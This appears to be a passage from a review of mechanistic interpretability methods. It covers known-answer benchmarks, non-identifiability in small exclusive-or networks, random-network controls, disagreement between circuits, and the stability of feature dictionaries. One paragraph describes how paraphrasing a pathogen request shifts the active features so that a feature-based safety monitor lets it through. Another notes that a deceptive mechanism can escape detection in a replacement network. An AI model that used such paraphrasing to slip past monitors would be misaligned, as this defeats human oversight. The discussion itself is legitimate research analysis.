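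Networks with similar weights can still behave differently under some methods. The gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, which Gupta and colleagues suggest may be because they trained the networks until patching gave perfect results. That could explain EAP's poor score, since its formula multiplies by a gradient. They argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on the most advanced language models, but this does not follow if the unusual training caused the failure, because a method such as EAP might then do better on an ordinary network.

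Khan and colleagues' results also show that a ranking of agents on built networks may not carry over to trained ones. They tested three of their agents on ten components that other researchers had identified in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained language model, as part of a circuit for adding three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one, although Gemini had been the best at identifying tasks on the built circuits. Gemini often treated activations that merely correlated with the answer as causes of it. The test covered a single circuit, whose reference descriptions come from experiments rather than from a known program.

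*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes 35 language models trained on natural text. In each pass, exactly $K$ neurons in a feed-forward layer are active, and the layer's output is the sum of $K$ known vectors. A researcher can therefore check whether a sparse autoencoder recovers the right components. The test is more realistic, but its answer key is less complete, because knowing which neurons are active does not reveal what they represent or what algorithm the whole network follows.

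A natural next step for solved games would be to train a network with InterpBench's method, using the Nim circuit as the target. If this worked, the network would have more natural weights, an intended circuit and an exact answer for each of the 512 positions. The circuit would be known only at the level of detail that the training controls. InterpBench specifies what each attention head should compute but not how the head's internal parts divide the work, so several more detailed descriptions could fit the same head, a problem known as non-identifiability.

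## Why the right answer does not settle the mechanism

Non-identifiability means that the available evidence fits more than one explanation equally well. It always arises when the only evidence is a list of correct answers. Suppose two networks, $N_1$ and $N_2$, give the same output for every input in a set $D$:

$$N_1(x) = N_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in D$$

Any test that uses only these inputs and outputs must give the same result for both networks. If a claim about internal steps is true of $N_1$ and false of $N_2$, that result must be wrong for one of them. The Nim network and a table of its moves are one such pair.

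Exclusive-or is a small enough function to show this in full. For inputs $a$ and $b$ that are 0 or 1, two networks that compute it are Garrido Merchán's gate, A, and an alternative, B:

$$\begin{aligned} A(a,b) &= \text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1) \\ B(a,b) &= \text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a) \end{aligned}$$

| $a$ | $b$ | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
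| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A counts the inputs that are 1, then uses its second unit to correct the total when both are. Network B has a separate unit for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1. The claim "one unit is active only when both inputs are 1" is true of A and false of B, but the last column is the same for both.

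Zeroing hidden units does distinguish the networks. When both inputs are 1, zeroing A's second unit changes its output from 0 to 2. B's units are already zero for that input, so zeroing them has no effect. The networks also disagree on an input outside the truth table. When both inputs are 0.5, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the answer in the same way. For example, doubling the weights and the constant that feed into a hidden unit, then halving the weights that lead out of it, leaves every output unchanged. An explanation of how A computes exclusive-or therefore also covers infinitely many other networks, but it does not cover B.

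### Many explanations of one small network

Even if a researcher knows all the weights of a particular network, several explanations of it may meet the usual standards. The first unit of network A takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. If any positive value counts as "true", the unit is an OR gate. If only 2 counts as "true", it is an AND gate. A consistency test requires the output to follow from these labels. The AND reading fails this test because both units would be "false" for the inputs 0, 0 and for the inputs 0, 1, although the outputs differ. In a larger network, more of the alternative readings can pass.

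In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, then tried every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could label each circuit's units as logic gates in 536 ways that passed the consistency test, giving 45,543 explanations of the same network.

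They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searching for places in the network that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each candidate with activation patching, which copies an intermediate value from a run on one input into a run on another. They counted a match as perfect if this changed the network's output exactly as it changed the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

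As the network's hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

The counts may exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits that differ by one harmless connection count as two. Exclusive-or also has only four basic inputs, so an explanation has few cases to get right. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though not significantly beyond four gates. An explanation of an endgame network would have to hold for hundreds of thousands of positions, which should eliminate many more candidates. But such a network is also far larger, which should add candidates, and nobody can enumerate its circuits to find out which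 effect is stronger.

### Explanations of untrained networks

An interpretability method can also return an explanation when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

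The paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model. Probes on the untrained network's activations did better than chance at predicting whether film reviews were positive or negative.

The remedy it proposes is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network. If $T$ is the method's score on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are its scores on $B$ randomised copies, the p-value is

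$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the copies that score at least as high as the trained network. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05. With 100 copies, the test gave these results for three kinds of probe:

| Probe | Trained network | Layers that beat guessing | Layers that beat the randomised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment of film reviews | BERT | all | none |
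| parts of speech | BERT | all | middle layers |
| location of named places | Pythia-160M | all | final layers |

The last row concerns a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. The randomised copies kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. The embeddings alone predicted the coordinates of places with an $r^2$ of about 0.45, and random layers only reduced this to 0.38. Most of the map was therefore in the embeddings, although the final trained layers added to it.

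This test measures what the trained layers add, so a probe that fails it may still have found real information. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can read from the embeddings even after they pass through random layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends controls that each test something different, including randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels and using partly trained networks. For a chess network, a version from early in training would probably be a harder control to beat than a random network, because it would have learned something about legal moves and material but little about endgames.

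An explanation that outperforms an untrained-network baseline may not be the only one that fits the evidence. All 45,543 of Méloux's explanations describe a trained network that computes exclusive-or perfectly. The paper therefore also recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence, with its statistical uncertainty, instead of picking one.

### When circuits differ

If two analyses produce different circuits, the difference may come from the networks or from the analysis. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied this with transformers that predict the next step of a short logical proof. Some problems need only one rule, such as proving "$p$ and $q$" from separate proofs of $p$ and $q$, while others combine rules. Because fixed rules generate the problems, the correct step and the rules it requires are always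 known.

Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary network with one trained to have 75 per cent of its weights at zero. They listed the ten most important attention heads in each, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. A high overlap would suggest a shared mechanism. But many heads had tied scores, so the result depended on how the program broke ties. On problems that both networks solved, the overlap was 0.67 when the program took tied heads in numerical order and 0.03 when it broke ties at random.

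The lower figure is not good evidence that the mechanisms differ, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. Two separately trained networks could do the same job with differently numbered heads. In one example, Sheng and Fu traced the same broad route through both networks, though the components differed.

Other results held up better. In the sparse network, the researchers removed the components found in the circuit for a combined problem but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the combined problems fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the problem, while accuracy on the single-rule problems stayed above 99 per cent. They recommend reporting how a circuit was extracted, how ties were broken and what overlap would be expected by chance.

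Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis on a much larger scale, using GPT-2 and the standard task of predicting which of two names completes a sentence. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and converted the circuits into short statements about where the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. A statement was produced for 7,561 of the combinations, and 73 per cent of the pairs of statements disagreed. The most common statement located the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common located it in the late layers.

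The circuits did carry some information. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size only by which layers they pointed to, 27 per cent of pairs disagreed, against 38 per cent for random circuits. This is one network and one task, but a researcher who ran a single analysis would not have known that an equally defensible one might contradict it.

Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but the circuits for each kind of word also worked on the other kind. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to reproduce at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

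A finding of "no difference" is convincing only if the test could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the same circuit analysis detected the difference.

Mahale considered whether harmless variation could explain the disagreements in GPT-2, and found that the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated. The two studies used different tasks and networks, so both could be right. Researchers need to test whether two circuits are interchangeable before concluding that a network has one mechanism or two.

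### Replacement networks

Feature dictionaries create another gap between an explanation and the network, because researchers read the explanation from a second network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests how stable these explanations are when a sentence is reworded. In its opening example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features related to disease. After a small paraphrase, the request activates features related to workplace culture instead, and a safety monitor that relied on them would let it through.

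Researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase across five families of language model. When they replaced one word with a synonym from a dictionary database, the average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of feature dictionary. When a language model rephrased the sentence, the average overlap was between 0.13 and 0.54.

These figures don't separate the dictionary's errors from changes in the model. A listed synonym can change the meaning of a sentence, and GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21 per cent of the one-word replacements, so a faithful dictionary should change in those cases too.

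Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the dictionary's error directly. For a sparse autoencoder, they looked for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\|x - \text{SAE}(x)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{H}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is a continuous region that contains the activations for the paraphrases, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error in any single activation. Searching for bad cases gives a lower limit on $\delta$, and a formal proof gives an upper limit. In GPT-2, both limits were higher in later layers. Training an autoencoder with this test in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90 per cent at one layer, but they could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay the same.

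Even a transcoder with zero error ($\delta = 0$) could have the wrong mechanism. It would compute the same outputs as the part of the network it replaces, as network B does for network A, but it could use different features to do so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* applies this to safety, concluding that failure to find a deceptive mechanism in a replacement network does not show that the original has none.

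Chess allows a cleaner version of the paraphrase test. In an ending without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board never changes the result, so a researcher can produce seven other versions of most positions with the same value. The network may still give different outputs for them, because it may not have learned the symmetry, but the researcher can check for this and look only at cases where the outputs stayed the same.

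### What interventions can settle

These criticisms don't make mechanisms unknowable. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a case where interventions leave only one explanation. A tiny network copies its input $X$ to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals $X$. A circuit with only $A$, only $B$ or both reproduces this output. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, and no general rule about simplicity can break the tie because the two units are interchangeable. The chess ending with two rooks has the same structure, because either rook is enough to win.

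If we set $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit with only $B$ would output 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. As long as one candidate is exactly right, further interventions can only reduce the number of candidates that fit.

It is hard to know which interventions to try. In a large network, a backup route may operate only in some contexts, so an experiment can easily miss it. Méloux's 159 matches all passed a patching test, so patching was not enough to single one out even in a very small network.

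Some disagreements between interpretations are only about the level of description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on which variables the researcher chooses to describe, and that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. A description of each unit and a one-line summary can both be correct. Differences in level don't account for Méloux's results, because that study fixed the level of description and looked for explanations that conflict.

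Whether an explanation needs to be unique may also depend on its use. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict a chess network's value output in king and pawn endings could use either the opposition or the key squares, if both predict it well. But to change how the network plays by editing its representation of the opposition, the researcher has to know whether the network has such a representation and uses it.

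Solved domains are more reliable for rejecting explanations than for confirming them. Many explanations may fit the evidence, but any that predicts the wrong output, or the wrong effect of an ablation, is false. If a method returns such an explanation for a network that plays Nim, its defenders cannot argue that the true answer is unknown.

A researcher can use a tablebase as evidence against an explanation of a network only where the network's output agrees with the table, because the explanation is about the network rather than the game. If the network's mechanism is known, as with the hand-specified endgame networks, the researcher can reject a wrong explanation even when the network's moves are bad.

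### From games to language models

A program can check many chess concepts exactly and list every position in an endgame with few pieces, but it can do neither for most of language. Results from games may therefore not apply to language models, and a method's successes are less likely to carry over than its failures.

A method's failure should carry over from solved games to other networks if it comes from the logic of the method. A probe can find information that a network never uses, whatever the information is about. Many circuits can also produce the same answer in any network with spare capacity, and there is direct evidence of this in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes sentences with the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289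 connections and shared only 96. Each had perfect accuracy when all other connections were set to zero.

The search selected the connections for their accuracy on the task, so one or both circuits may solve it in a way that the full network does not. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 normally uses several overlapping mechanisms, but this result alone does not support so strong a claim. It does show that an accurate circuit need not be the only one.

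In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested individual neurons in the full network using two-step questions. One such question leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three small language models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba.

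Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, changing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change the preferred answer. Changing 12 random neurons never changed it. It would therefore be misleading to say "these 12 neurons produce the answer", even though the experiment behind that summary was sound.

The same study found that comparison with random neurons can be too weak a test. On questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other cities had almost no effect either. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they probably held no information about any particular city.

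Other failures may be specific to games or to the test networks. Removing a chess piece can leave an illegal position, and edge attribution patching may have done badly on the InterpBench networks because their gradients were unusually small. A researcher needs to know what caused a negative result before applying it to language models. The same is true of the attribution rankings that changed from one game test to another.

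The successes of these methods on games depend partly on advantages that language lacks. Probes and edits work well on Othello-GPT partly because the board labels are exact. A paragraph of text may not make clear who is speaking or what they believe, so a probe for either would have to learn from uncertain labels. Language also has no complete list of cases, so an unnoticed shortcut can remain in the data however many controls a researcher uses. Language models also use the same components for many different tasks, so an intervention that is precise in a game network could have many side effects in a language model.

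Researchers could measure part of this loss in chess by giving a method a small, biased sample of positions, some deliberately mislabeled, and using the complete tablebase only to score the result. If the method works only when it has every position and perfect labels, its success in chess is little evidence of how it would perform on text.
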